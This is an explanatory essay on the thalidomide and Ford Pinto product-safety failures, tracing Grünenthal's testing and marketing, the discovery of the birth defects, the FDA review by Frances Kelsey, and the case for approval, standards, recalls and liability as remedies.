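# Thalidomide and the Ford Pinto: profit, product safety and the case for reviewing new technology before sale

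## What are the two cases, and how can law make products safer?

Thalidomide and the Ford Pinto are two of the best-known product-safety failures of the twentieth century. Thalidomide was a sleeping pill that damaged children in the womb. The Pinto was a cheap car that could catch fire when hit from behind by another vehicle. Criminologists, teachers of business ethics and campaigners cite such cases to argue that companies left to themselves will sell dangerous products. Many conclude that a public authority should examine new products before they go on sale.

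West Germany's Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in October 1957 under the name Contergan. It seemed unusually safe for a sedative, because even large doses appeared to do no harm, and doctors came to recommend it for morning sickness. Companies sold it in 46 countries, and by the late 1950s it sold almost as well as aspirin, according to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. But thalidomide is a teratogen, a substance that causes malformations in an embryo or fetus. It injured more than 10,000 children, many of whom had missing or shortened arms and legs. In 1961 two doctors, Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia, independently traced the injuries to the drug, and it came off the German market late that year. It never went on general sale in the United States, where Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration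 (FDA), kept asking for better evidence.

Ford launched the Pinto in September 1970 to compete with small imports such as the Volkswagen Beetle, and built more than three million of them in ten years. The fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could puncture it. In May 1972 a Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it. The fire fatally burned the driver, Lilly Gray, and disfigured her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. A jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages, money beyond the victim's loss that is meant to punish the defendant and deter others. The trial judge cut this to $3.5 million. *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), the California Court of Appeal's decision, sets out the evidence. Ford recalled 1.5 million cars in June 1978.

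The number of victims is uncertain in both cases. Nobody knows how many thalidomide babies died at or before birth. *The Underbelly of the Drug Industry* (Mokhiber, 1984), a review of a book by the criminologist John Braithwaite, reports that he put the deaths at birth as high as 16,000. *Pinto Madness* (Mother Jones, 1977), the article that made the Pinto notorious, gave 500 burn deaths as a conservative estimate. Federal investigators had counted 27 deaths in rear-end Pinto crashes with fire by mid-1977.

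### Why people teach them together

The two products have almost nothing in common technically, but their histories are similar. In each case, a company introduced something new, people who had no means of judging the danger were hurt, and the matter reached court years later. Prosecutors brought criminal charges in both cases and won neither. The German court dropped the case against Grünenthal after more than two years of trial, without finding the company guilty or innocent, and the company agreed to pay $31 million to the German children, as Mokhiber relates. An Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide in 1980.

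Writers on corporate wrongdoing often set cars beside drugs or medical devices. *Decyzje ekonomiczne w świetle etyki* (Chmielewska, 2015), a Polish study of business ethics, examines one controversy from the car industry and one from the drug industry, and concludes that firms seeking maximum profit will exploit vague or missing laws and manipulate data. Russell Mokhiber's book of 36 corporate cases, reviewed in Publishers Weekly, covers both deaths from mechanical defects in cars and birth defects from thalidomide. Hills's anthology *Corporate Violence: Injury and Death for Profit* includes both the Pinto and the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that its maker kept marketing despite evidence of serious infections. Third Bit's blog essay *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* (2026) pairs thalidomide with a different car, the Chevrolet Corvair, and applies the lesson to software and AI companies.

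These authors chose their cases because something had gone badly wrong. Such cases are good evidence that firms sometimes trade safety for money, but we can't reliably infer from them how often this happens, because they leave out every drug that a company abandoned in the laboratory and every car that engineers fixed before launch.

### The argument

The argument that people draw from the two cases runs roughly as follows:

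1. Profit rewards a company for selling early and cheaply.
2. Buyers cannot see the danger, so they do not avoid the company that skimps on safety.
3. Therefore someone else must check the product before it goes on sale.

The claim about profit rests on what economists call an externality, a harm that a decision causes to people who did not make it. Ford's managers decided where to put the fuel tank, and a boy who had not even chosen the car was burned as a result. The children injured by thalidomide had not bought or taken the drug themselves.

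The claim about buyers is that they "cannot evaluate risks they cannot observe", as Third Bit puts it. This is a problem of hidden information, in which one party to a sale lacks facts that bear on whether to buy. A pregnant woman cannot test whether a sedative crosses the placenta, and nobody in a showroom can tell what a fuel tank will do in a collision.

Without that second claim, the argument fails even if companies are greedy. If buyers knew all the risks, those who wanted a safer car would pay more for one and some company would build it. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* argues that in a well-functioning market with fully informed consumers, firms would supply an efficient level of safety even without liability law. (Efficient here means as much safety as buyers think worth its price, which is less than perfect safety.) A duty to disclose would help when the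 maker knows about a danger and keeps quiet, but finding dangers that nobody has looked for would require a duty to test.

The conclusion is the weakest part of the argument. If companies gain from haste and buyers cannot see the risk, the market alone will probably supply too little safety. But this does not show that the remedy has to come before sale, or even that a government remedy would do better. In *Setting Safety Standards*, Cheit (1990) names the exploding Pinto as the sort of horror story that makes people distrust unregulated business, then describes the failures of regulators as well as those of the market. American agencies were slow, most rules from the product-safety and workplace-safety agencies ended up in court, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission spent substantial resources on matchbook covers and swimming pool slides.

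### Four points at which law can act

Law can address dangerous products in four ways: approval before sale, published standards that makers certify their own products meet, monitoring and recall after sale, and liability in court.

Pre-market approval is a rule that a company may not sell a product until a public authority has examined evidence about it and agreed. In the United States, for example, the maker of a new pesticide pays for the tests, submits the results to the Environmental Protection Agency and waits for a licence. The lawyer and engineer Peter Huber called this method "screening" and was struck by its burden of proof. The agency need not show that a new product is dangerous, because it can keep the product off the market by saying that it does not know (Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*).

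Huber thought this did more harm than good. If the tests for a pesticide cost $20 million and the maker expects to earn $19 million from it, the maker will never submit it, however safe it is. The people who would have gained from the missing product do not know what they have lost, so they do not complain to Congress. Huber also doubted that anyone can judge a new product well so early, when there is no record of harm and the benefits are still guesswork. These drawbacks are real, and anyone arguing for approval has to show that the harm it prevents is greater.

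With published standards and self-certification, an authority specifies what a product must do, the maker declares that the product does it, and the authority checks afterwards. The United States has required seat belts in new cars since 1968, for example, but no official inspects a new model before it reaches the dealers. This approach also moves the burden of proof to the authority. Huber cites a 1980 Supreme Court decision on benzene, a chemical that causes cancer, which held that the federal workplace-safety agency had to demonstrate a "significant risk" before it could impose a limit, rather than employers having to prove their workplaces safe. The drawback is that nobody can write a standard for a danger until someone has recognised it.

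Private bodies also write standards. Cheit cites a federal estimate that the United States had 32,000 private standards in 1983, though most dealt with routine matters such as making parts interchangeable. Some have real force. People in the trade told Cheit that no one could market an electrical appliance in the country without a listing from Underwriters Laboratories, a private body. So the "someone else" in the argument could be a private tester whose approval carries weight with retailers and under city building codes.

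Post-market monitoring means collecting reports of harm after sale, so that a maker or regulator can correct the product or withdraw it. It cannot begin until people have been harmed. The usual tool is a recall, the return of products already sold for repair or removal, either by order or by agreement with the regulator. Within two months of launching the Pinto, Ford recalled 26,000 of the cars because the accelerator could stick, a fault unrelated to the fuel tank. Drivers notice a stuck accelerator immediately and know what to blame. Thalidomide's harm was far harder to trace, because months passed between taking the pill and the birth. Lenz's early questionnaires to the parents of malformed infants and to their doctors showed that about a fifth of the mothers had taken the drug. When he asked again about thalidomide specifically, half of the parents reported it, as Tantibanchachai recounts.

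Product liability is the law under which a maker pays people injured by a defective product. Besides the punitive award, the jury gave Richard Grimshaw about $2.5 million for his injuries. A company that expects to pay such awards has a reason to prevent the injuries. Huber liked that courts deal with harm that has already happened, at a time when everyone knows the product's benefits. He conceded that the system was cumbersome and erratic, diverted too much money to lawyers, and often left the injured with the impossible task of proving what had caused their injury.

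In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) gave four considerations for a legislature choosing between liability and regulation: whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk, whether that party could pay for all the harm, whether the victims would in fact sue, and what each system costs to run. By these criteria, liability works fairly well for car fires, because the cause is visible and the maker is rich and knows more about the car than any official does. It works badly for drugs that cause birth defects, because it may take years to link the injury to the pill, and the cost of lifelong care for thousands of children could ruin a mid-sized drug company. In the working-paper version, Shavell (1983) concluded that the law should directly constrain activities that pose significant health hazards.

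Courts still have a role. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), the regulator knows too little about the risk, and the threat of a lawsuit is weaker when a company might escape suit or be unable to pay. Using both regulation and lawsuits is generally better than relying on either alone.

### What the law required before each case

Until 1966 the United States had no federal safety standards for cars, and an injured driver's main recourse was to sue. Road deaths were approaching 50,000 a year. In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which attacked General Motors over the rear suspension of the Corvair. The company hired private detectives to look for damaging information about him, and its president had to apologise before the Senate. In 1966 Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which created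 federal standards, left manufacturers to certify their own cars, and required them to tell owners about safety defects.

When the Pinto went on sale in 1970, American law already had safety standards, a procedure for defects and liability in the courts. It lacked only approval before sale, but the standards were incomplete. Standard 301, the federal safety standard on fuel leakage in crashes, covered only frontal impacts. A test for rear impacts was still a proposal, so Ford broke no federal fuel-system rule by selling a car that would have failed it.

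Drug law in the United States was older and stricter. A 1906 act dealt mainly with adulterated drugs and some points of labelling. In 1937 a company sold an anti-infective drug, sulfanilamide, dissolved in a chemical relative of antifreeze. It had checked the mixture for taste and colour but had done no safety tests, and all of this was legal, as FDA historian John Swann explains in the agency's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. Reports of deaths arrived within days. The following year Congress required companies to file evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

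The 1938 law did not require full pre-market approval. An application took effect automatically if the FDA did not act on it within 60 days, and the company did not have to show that the drug worked. But the agency could object, and Kelsey did so when the thalidomide application reached her in September 1960.

West Germany and Britain required no comparable approval. No German counterpart to Kelsey had examined the evidence and found it satisfactory, although Third Bit describes thalidomide as "approved in West Germany in 1957". Grünenthal itself judged that Contergan was safe enough to sell, though injured families could go to court afterwards.

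## How did thalidomide reach pregnant women, and what did its makers know?

Grünenthal based its confidence in Contergan on very little testing. The company was a family-run penicillin maker whose chemists first made thalidomide in 1954, and it applied for a patent that year. Its pharmacologist Herbert Keller later testified that he and the chemist Wilhelm Kunz had come across the compound during other work and noticed a modest sedative effect. Ruthenberg (2016), in *About the Futile Dream of an Entirely Riskless and Fully Effective Remedy*, notes that little is known about this early period and complains that the company has never given a trustworthy account of it.

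### What Grünenthal tested

Kunz, Keller and the company's chief scientist, Heinrich Mückter, published their animal experiments in 1956. They hung a cage of eight mice on a spring, so that the animals' movements dipped a wire into acid and released hydrogen. Less hydrogen meant calmer mice. The researchers counted half the normal activity as "sleep", so the drug could qualify as a sleeping pill without putting any mouse to sleep.

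Thalidomide made its name because it killed no mice in tests, even at doses above 5,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Phenobarbitone killed half of a test group at 300 milligrams per kilogram, and glutethimide, a rival sleeping pill, did the same at 600. People were using barbiturates such as phenobarbitone to kill themselves, so a sedative with no known lethal dose was attractive.

*The History of Thalidomide* (Botting, 2002) explains a flaw in the main safety claim. Thalidomide hardly dissolves in water, and nobody at Grünenthal had measured how much of it reached the blood. The mice may have survived simply because they absorbed so little. George Somers, chief pharmacologist at Distillers, the company that sold the drug in Britain, raised this possibility in print. Some months after his first experiments, while the pills were still on sale, he tried a finely ground version in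 sugar solution, similar to a syrup that Grünenthal had just launched as safe for children. He was shocked to find it highly toxic to mice.

Trials on people began in the spring of 1955 and needed no official permission. The clinical report that appeared alongside the mouse study covered 300 patients, but it had no placebo group and did not state how long the treatment lasted. Lenz later wrote that neither paper should have been accepted for publication. According to Ruthenberg, the early trials were far too short to reveal damage that developed slowly.

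### How the drug sold

The company first sold thalidomide in November 1956, as an ingredient in a flu remedy called Grippex. It began selling Contergan without prescription on 1 October 1957. Manufacturers decided for themselves how to test a new drug, according to *Gerichtsverfahren im Contergan-Fall*, by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2017).

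German law forbade advertising sleeping pills to the public, so Grünenthal promoted thalidomide through doctors and pharmacists. It sent circulars to about 50,000 of them, recommending the drug for poor sleep, fear, nervousness, menopausal problems and much else. Its early leaflets also advocated use in pregnancy, according to *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil*. *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) describes sample packets that doctors could give free to patients with morning sickness. Grünenthal's marketing drew on a 1958 study of breastfeeding women, none of whom was pregnant.

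Grünenthal licensed the drug widely, including to Astra in Sweden, Dainippon in Japan and Richardson-Merrell in the United States. Distillers, a company better known for alcoholic drinks, began selling it in Britain in 1958 and offered it as a safer replacement for barbiturates, especially for pregnant women. Its British and Australian name was Distaval, and few people outside the trade would have known that it was the same drug as Contergan.

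By the time complaints about thalidomide became serious, Grünenthal could hardly afford to lose the product. According to the company's own figures, given in *Contergan* (Großbölting and Lenhard-Schramm, 2017), about 350,000 West Germans took the drug every day at the end of 1959, about 700,000 by October 1960, and about a million a year later. Some five million took it at one time or another. In the winter of 1960 it earned Grünenthal more than a million marks a month, close to half of the company's turnover. The workforce grew from 420 in 1954 to 1,300 in 1961.

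### The nerve damage

The first complaints were of numbness and tingling, which began in the feet and then spread to the hands, in adults who had taken Contergan for months. The cause was polyneuritis, an inflammation of many nerves at once, and some patients did not fully recover.

According to the parliamentary research service, isolated reports of side effects reached Grünenthal as early as 1958. Botting describes a flow of reports from pharmacists and doctors beginning in April 1959. That October a neurologist, Dr R. Voss, wrote to ask whether the drug might be poisoning the nerves of three of his patients. Grünenthal falsely answered that "no such side effects have come to our notice".

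Voss presented his cases at a congress in Düsseldorf on 30 April 1960. Two weeks earlier, in an internal memo quoted by Ruthenberg, Mückter had noted that more and more doctors and pharmacists wanted Contergan on prescription. "Everything must be done to avoid prescription enforcement", he wrote, since over-the-counter sales already made up a substantial part of turnover. Mückter himself received a cut of every package of thalidomide sold, according to Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide*.

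This memo is very direct evidence of motive. It shows that a senior scientist knew complaints were increasing and wanted to keep the drug on open sale because of the money.

Grünenthal's representatives also tried to persuade a neurologist named Frenkel to withdraw or delay a paper on 20 patients. He refused, but for unclear reasons the paper did not appear until May 1961. By then a Scottish doctor, Leslie Florence, had described four cases in the British Medical Journal, on 31 December 1960. By the end of May 1961, nineteen months after Voss's letter, at least 1,300 cases were known and the company had applied to make the drug prescription-only.

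Restricting the drug earlier would probably have spared many children, because consumption doubled between the end of 1959 and October 1960. But a prescription rule alone would not have prevented the disaster, because doctors were recommending the drug to pregnant women. Sweden sold it only on prescription from the beginning and still had more than 100 injured children. A clear warning about nerve damage would have done more, because it would have destroyed the drug's reputation as harmless.

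### How Lenz and McBride found the cause

Most of the injured babies had phocomelia, in which the long bones of the arms or legs are short or missing and the hands or feet sit close to the trunk. The condition is normally very rare. When the Munich gynaecologist Weidenbach described a case in 1959, he could find nothing like it in the German literature, and the records of Bavaria's institution for disabled children, which went back to 1913, contained no case either. In September 1960 two paediatricians, Kosenow and Pfeiffer, reported two children born on consecutive days in the same small town. By 1961 West Germany clearly had an epidemic. One clinic in Krefeld that had seen four cases of limb deformity in all of the 1950s saw 13 in ten months.

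Finding the cause was much harder than it looks in hindsight. Lenz asked one parent about new medicines and received a list of ten drugs that did not include Contergan. Another paediatrician, Weicker, came close to the answer in August 1961, when he found Contergan in the histories of five of 20 cases. He dropped the idea because someone had wrongly told him that many Americans were taking thalidomide and that there was no epidemic there.

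The breakthrough came on 11 November 1961, when the mother of a girl born without arms told Lenz that she had taken Contergan. The next day a father told him that he suspected the drug because he had read that it could damage nerves. The neurologists' complaints, which Grünenthal had tried to keep quiet, thus helped to reveal that the drug also caused birth defects. Lenz then telephoned Karl Schulte-Hillen, the father of an injured boy, who had been helping him interview families. Schulte-Hillen's wife did not at first remember taking the drug, but then recalled that the whole family had taken a sedative after her father's funeral, when she was one month pregnant. A pill or two on a single evening was enough to cause the injury, and a mother could easily forget having taken them.

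Lenz telephoned Mückter on 15 November, then wrote to demand that the company withdraw the drug. At a paediatricians' conference that weekend he said he suspected a particular substance but did not name it. Grünenthal sent three representatives to Hamburg, who demanded his files and warned him of legal consequences if his accusations proved false. On 24 November, at a meeting with health officials in Düsseldorf, they offered a label warning against use in pregnancy. After they had left, the officials decided this was not enough and resolved to have sales stopped. Two days later the newspaper Welt am Sonntag published the story. Grünenthal announced the withdrawal within hours, and Contergan left the market on 27 November. The company told the German medical association that it was acting because press reports had "undermined the basis of scientific discussion".

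McBride had linked thalidomide to malformations five months earlier, from far fewer cases. He was an obstetrician at a Sydney hospital with about 4,000 births a year, and in seven years of practice he had never seen phocomelia there. On 4 May 1961 he delivered a baby with malformed arms. A second such baby was born 20 days later and a third on 8 June. He checked the mothers' notes and found that Distaval was the only drug all three had received. On 13 June he persuaded the hospital to stop using it.

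Three cases are weak proof, but they were enough for one hospital to switch to another sedative, since it had little to lose. McBride tried to test the drug on animals himself, then asked the professor of pharmacology at the University of Sydney, who did not think the evidence justified the expense. He also told Distillers' Australian representatives. According to Botting, head office received the warning only on 21 November, at almost the same time as the news from Germany. What happened in between is disputed. Lenz said in a 1992 lecture, reprinted on Whonamedit's *Widukind Lenz* page, that there were only conflicting accounts without documents to support them. According to BioEdge, Michael Magazanik, a lawyer who won a large settlement for Australian victims, accuses a Distillers manager named Poole of building up a stock of eight million pills in a Sydney warehouse although he knew what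 they might do. Magazanik was an advocate for one side, and Poole is dead and cannot answer the accusation.

McBride's letter in The Lancet of 16 December 1961 was the first published report of the danger. He reported severe malformations in almost 20 per cent of babies whose mothers had taken the drug in pregnancy, compared with a rate of about 1.5 per cent for malformations in general. Lenz and Knapp (1962) reported in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie* that the new pattern of injury had affected 0.17 per cent of all newborns in Hamburg, or about one in 600, while other malformations had not increased.

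Some experts still doubted that thalidomide caused the birth defects. Josef Warkany, perhaps the leading authority on birth defects, pointed out in April 1962 that some women had taken the drug in pregnancy and had healthy children, while some mothers of injured children denied taking it. The mothers of the healthy children had taken it too late in pregnancy to do this kind of harm, and some of those who denied taking it had unknowingly done so in mixtures not labelled as containing it. Warkany was finally convinced when the epidemic disappeared after the drug was withdrawn.

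Thalidomide stayed on sale in Belgium, Brazil, Canada, Italy and Japan for months after its withdrawal in Germany. Swedish doctors read that the Germans had withdrawn Contergan but did not realise that it was the same drug as their own Neurosedyn.

### Could earlier tests have revealed the danger?

Grünenthal has long maintained that it could not have known about the danger to embryos. Its chief executive, Harald Stock, said in 2012 that the company had followed the scientific knowledge and industry standards of the time. RAPS's *After 50 years victims finally receive apology* quotes his regret that the danger "could not be detected by the tests that we and others carried out". This is true of the tests done before the drug went on sale, because none of them involved a pregnant animal.

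Whether the company should have run such a test is harder to say. Botting's best evidence is another sedative, meprobamate. In 1954 its developer, Frank Berger, reported testing it on mice, rats, dogs and monkeys. In the longest test, he fed it to rats for 15 months, mated them in the twelfth week and examined the young for abnormalities. A maker of sedatives could have read this three years before Contergan went on sale. The fear of substances that damage genes or embryos was also familiar in the 1950s, and Großbölting and Lenhard-Schramm's book has a chapter on it. Wartime research had already shown that quinine crosses the placenta in rabbits.

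Ruthenberg disagrees and calls the harm to embryos "a real accident and no fault". He argues that neither legislators nor manufacturers asked for birth-defect tests, and that nobody would have known which experiment to run or which animal to use.

The meprobamate study refutes the strongest version of this defence, because it shows that at least one laboratory knew how to breed treated rats and examine their litters. One study does not show that such testing was standard in the industry, so the evidence supports a more limited criticism. Grünenthal had the means to run an existing test but promoted the drug for pregnant women without doing so, which leaves it with less excuse than a company that had never mentioned pregnancy.

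Testing thalidomide on pregnant rabbits would very probably have revealed the danger. Somers began giving it to pregnant rabbits in November 1961 and published his results five months later. Their young had shortened front legs, much like the limb defects seen in the children. He had used a high dose, 150 milligrams per kilogram, but he later got the same effect with 30. Even at the high dose, the peak level in the rabbits' blood was only about three times the level in people taking normal doses.

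Results in rats were less consistent. Within a year of the withdrawal, one laboratory had produced malformed rats, but most found that the embryos died and were reabsorbed by the mother, leaving smaller litters of apparently normal young. Other experiments found no effect, and Botting gives several practical reasons. Rats often eat deformed pups during the night, so researchers have to deliver the pups surgically. The small skeletons must be stained to make the defects visible. Thalidomide also breaks down quickly in alkaline solution, so many researchers were probably giving their animals an inactive residue.

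Part of the difference is biological. Ruthenberg cites a 1977 study that found no malformations in rodents, and molecular biologists have since shown that cereblon, the protein thalidomide binds to, differs slightly between mice and people. So if Grünenthal had copied Berger's rat experiment, it might well have seen small litters but no deformed young. A curious scientist would have investigated the small litters, but men who had never checked whether their drug reached the bloodstream might not have. Botting has "no doubt" that the two-species tests British experts recommended after the disaster would have caught the danger. He is probably right, because those tests included the rabbit, but it is less clear that anyone would have chosen the rabbit in 1956.

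There was also some warning from a human case. On 25 December 1956, nine months before Contergan went on sale, the wife of a Grünenthal employee who had brought home samples of the drug gave birth to a girl without ears. Writers on the case often call this girl the first victim, and in hindsight she almost certainly was.

Her birth is weak evidence of what the company knew. Babies are sometimes born with malformations for no discoverable reason, she did not have the shortened limbs that later made doctors suspicious, and nobody connected her injury with the drug until she was nearly five. To see the link, Grünenthal would have needed a record of which employees' wives took the samples and how their pregnancies turned out, and nobody has shown that it kept one. It gave its own staff an unlicensed drug and learned nothing from the results, which is consistent with the rest of its research.

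The case against Grünenthal is stronger for the years after the launch. Chemistry World's *Fifty years after the event Grünenthal issues an apology* reports that Martin Johnson, the director of Britain's Thalidomide Trust, replied to Stock that there was much evidence the company knew of the harm. It is beyond dispute that the company knew of the nerve damage, but nobody has produced a document as plain as Mückter's memo to show that it knew of the birth defects before November 1961. Magazanik's argument does not depend on such a document. He holds that the companies' managers passed up repeated chances to cut the toll short in several countries. Even Ruthenberg, who excuses the lack of tests in pregnancy, finds the failure to report side effects morally inexcusable.

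### The toll

Thalidomide does most of its damage between about the 20th and the 36th day after conception. This starts roughly a week after a missed period, when many women do not yet know that they are pregnant. The size of the dose makes little difference. A single tablet taken during this time could cause the full range of injuries, according to *Peripheral Nerve Dysfunction in Middle-Aged Subjects Born with Thalidomide Embryopathy*. Vargesson, a developmental biologist, attributes the injuries to the drug killing new blood vessels, which stops the tissue forming at that time from growing. Ears, eyes, heart and limbs all form at around the same time, which is why so many survivors have several injuries and no two have quite the same ones.

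The usual estimate is that thalidomide injured more than 10,000 children. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* puts about 5,000 of them in West Germany. Großbölting and Lenhard-Schramm, however, treat 10,000 as the upper limit. Lenz counted 3,049 living German victims in 1988, but the German foundation for the victims had registered only 2,646 by March 2016, including 284 who had died. Doctors had no duty to report cases, and damage to internal organs can go unrecognised for decades.

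The usual estimate is that about 40 per cent of the children died at or soon after birth, though RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, puts it at about half. Both figures are consistent with charities' estimate, which DW's *Thalidomide apology rejected* reports, that 5,000 to 6,000 survivors were living in 2012.

A woman who took the drug before the critical days would probably have miscarried, according to Vargesson, and would have had no reason to blame a sleeping pill. Ruthenberg suggests that perhaps five times as many died as were born with injuries. Stuff's *Ex-head of Thalidomide maker apologises* (2021) puts the total of miscarriages, deaths and injured children at more than 100,000. No records exist that could confirm or refute these numbers, so they are best treated as guesses.

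### The Aachen trial and the money

Prosecutors in Aachen opened an investigation at the end of 1961 and brought charges in March 1967. The trial of Grünenthal's senior managers and scientists began on 27 May 1968, on charges of causing bodily harm and, in some instances, negligent killing. It became the largest criminal trial in modern German history up to that time, and soon centred on disputes between expert witnesses. Lenz showed the court a graph in which malformed births rose and fell eight months after thalidomide sales did. The defence answered, according to Time's *Thalidomide on Trial*, that statistics cannot prove a cause and that no one could link the drug to a child's injury without knowing how it worked in the body.

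The court ended the case without a verdict on 18 December 1970, but its written decision considered who was at fault for the nerve damage. The judges did not blame Grünenthal for inadequate testing before sale, because even a conscientious trial would not necessarily have revealed the damage, known as polyneuritis. They severely criticised the company's later conduct, finding that it had told doctors and patients too late and too little. They held that the manufacturer must bear the risk while a danger is suspected but unproven, because the patient does not know about it, and must therefore act even on slight suspicion. The judges also criticised the health authorities for hesitating even after they had heard of the problem. Some German states were still refusing to require a prescription when others had already done so.

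By then the company had agreed to pay the children, and in December 1971 parliament passed a law setting up a foundation to distribute the money. The law guaranteed the victims a pension but extinguished every claim against Grünenthal, its owners and its staff. Germany's highest courts upheld this in 1975 and 1976. Ilonka Stebritz, a spokeswoman for the German victims' association, later put the fund at 150 million euros for some 3,000 people, in Fox News' *German drug firm makes first apology for thalidomide*. That is about 50,000 euros each for a lifetime of disability. In 2008 Grünenthal promised another 50 million euros, and it has always paid without accepting legal liability.

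British families had to bargain with Distillers. The company made its offer conditional on every family accepting it, so families who urgently needed the money put pressure on those who held out. One survivor told the Wellcome Collection that he came home from school to find three people urging his parents to sign and his father, a soldier for 27 years, in tears. Six families refused. The Sunday Times, edited by Harold Evans, then took up the cause, and in 1973 Distillers settled for about £20 million.

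Grünenthal did not apologise until 2012, when Stock unveiled a memorial in Stolberg, the company's home town. He asked the victims to regard "our long silence as a sign of the shock" that their fate had caused. Many German survivors stayed away. Freddie Astbury of Thalidomide Agency UK said that if the company was serious it should start helping people financially, and lawyers for the Australian survivor Lynette Rowe called the apology "pathetic", as The Local's *Thalidomide maker says sorry 50 years later* (2012) reported. But Germany's ombudsman for disabled people, Hubert Hüppe, told DW that the apology was overdue and that he was glad the company was owning up.

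Relations between Grünenthal and survivors in Germany have improved since then. In 2021 Michael Wirtz, a shareholder and the founder's son, apologised on behalf of the family that owns the company, first in a private conversation with a survivor and then in a video shown at an event for the 60th anniversary of the drug's withdrawal. By 2025 the company's own foundation, which pays for things like adapted kitchens and cars, had helped more than 1,000 people, according to Grünenthal's *Thalidomide* page.

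*The U.S. has more thalidomide survivors than the government admits* (Weingartner, September 2026) reports on Americans whose mothers were given thalidomide by their doctors without being told what it was, and who now want the government to recognise them as survivors.

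## Why was thalidomide never approved in the United States?

Thalidomide never went on sale in the United States because the FDA spent fourteen months telling the company that its evidence was incomplete, and then news of the birth defects arrived from Germany. Meanwhile, the company was giving the pills to doctors, and about 20,000 Americans took them.

### The 60-day rule

The *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938) was still in force. For each application, an FDA chemist checked how the company made the drug and kept it pure, a pharmacologist checked the animal tests, and a medical officer checked the trials in people.

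FDA reviewers had 60 days to act on a drug application before approval became automatic. In *Autobiographical Reflections*, a memoir drawn largely from interviews she gave between 1974 and 1992, Kelsey recalls that someone would remind them on the 59th day to make sure a letter had gone out. She understood that the agency had once missed a deadline. It had only about a dozen medical officers to review new drugs, and several of them worked half-time.

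The reviewers could hold up a drug just by telling the company in writing that its application was incomplete and listing what was missing. A serious gap in any one of the three parts was enough. When the company sent more material, another 60 days began. In Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, Jennifer Vanderbes, who wrote a book about thalidomide in America, calls this a loophole and says Kelsey learned of it from Barbara Moulton, an FDA whistleblower. The practice sounds routine in Kelsey's memoir, where she recalls that the agency's chemists taught the medical officers how to write such letters and which sections of the law to use.

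Reviewers also had a good reason to settle their doubts early, because withdrawing an approval once they had given it was slow and tedious.

### What the reviewers objected to

Kelsey joined the FDA on 1 August 1960. In early September she received an application to sell thalidomide under the name Kevadon from the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati, part of Richardson-Merrell. It was only her second application, and her supervisors gave it to her because they expected no trouble with a sleeping pill. Merrell probably expected none either, and Kelsey later suspected that the company had prepared the application carelessly because the drug was already selling well in Europe.

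All three reviewers found problems. The chemist, Lee Geismar, had trained in Germany and noticed mistakes in Merrell's translations of the German documents. The pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, thought the animal results looked good but asked how much of the drug the animals had absorbed, a weakness that Somers also spotted in Britain. Kelsey reviewed about thirty doctors' reports and found that most were "more testimonials than scientific studies".

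On 10 November 1960, as the 60 days ran out, she wrote to Merrell that the application was incomplete. Nobody at the FDA had yet heard about the nerve damage or the birth defects, so this first refusal was based entirely on the poor quality of the evidence.

Warsh (2018), a historian who has written a book about Kelsey, follows the scholar Daniel Carpenter in stressing that she belonged to a team applying new professional standards, although people often tell the story as one woman against a powerful company. Kelsey also said she was part of a team, but admitted that the three reviewers worked in separate departments and were "not much of a team".

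But Kelsey faced most of the pressure. Merrell had five tons of thalidomide in American warehouses and wanted to start selling it by Christmas, the best season for sedatives. Its representative, Joseph Murray, telephoned repeatedly. He came to Washington in December with a colleague and new data, and in January he complained to Kelsey's superiors and suggested that they find another reviewer, but they kept her on the case. "Most of the things they called me, you wouldn't print", she told the Washington Post in 1962, according to *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, a local history published by the Washington broadcaster WETA.

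She was forgiving about this in her memoir, where she wrote that bullying by industry went with the job. But in a memo at the time, she warned that a reviewer under such pressure might give in instead of quitting.

### The nerve-damage letter and the pregnancy question

Because of a postal strike, Kelsey did not receive the issue of the British Medical Journal with Florence's letter about nerve damage until late January or early February 1961. Murray telephoned her several times in February without mentioning the letter. When she asked him about it on 23 February, he admitted that he had seen it. A week earlier, he had written urgently to Distillers to ask about the nerve damage. Distillers had been printing a warning on its labels since August 1960, the month before Merrell applied.

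It is unclear how much Merrell knew when it applied. Kelsey recalled that the FDA investigated thoroughly but could not establish that the company had been negligent. She thought that if Merrell really had learned of the nerve damage from a medical journal, it had researched the drug very poorly.

Kelsey had been able to say only that the evidence was thin, but now she could ask about a specific injury, nerve damage. She told Merrell to question the doctors who had given the drug to patients for long periods, and several American cases turned up. Murray travelled to Europe and reported that the effect was not very serious and might come from a poor diet, a claim Kelsey never saw in the medical literature. In May 1961 she wrote to him that the company had apparently known of the nerve damage without "forthrightly" disclosing it. He considered the letter slightly libellous.

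Because a few months of thalidomide could injure an adult's nerves, she also wanted to know what up to nine months of it might do to a fetus. She had helped carry out the wartime research showing that fetal rabbits could not break down quinine at all. Doctors had also recently learned that the antibiotic chloramphenicol was especially toxic to very small babies, and that some hormones given to prevent miscarriage could masculinise girls in the womb.

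Merrell said it knew of no problems in pregnancy, but it had studied only the last months, and even that study was weak evidence. It appeared in June 1961 under the name of Ray Nulsen, a Cincinnati obstetrician. According to Lost Women of Science's *The Devil in the Details* (2024), Nulsen later admitted in a deposition that Merrell's director of clinical research, a friend of his, had written the whole paper. Nulsen had no copies of any reports to the company. He had passed on his results by telephone, or perhaps over lunch or golf.

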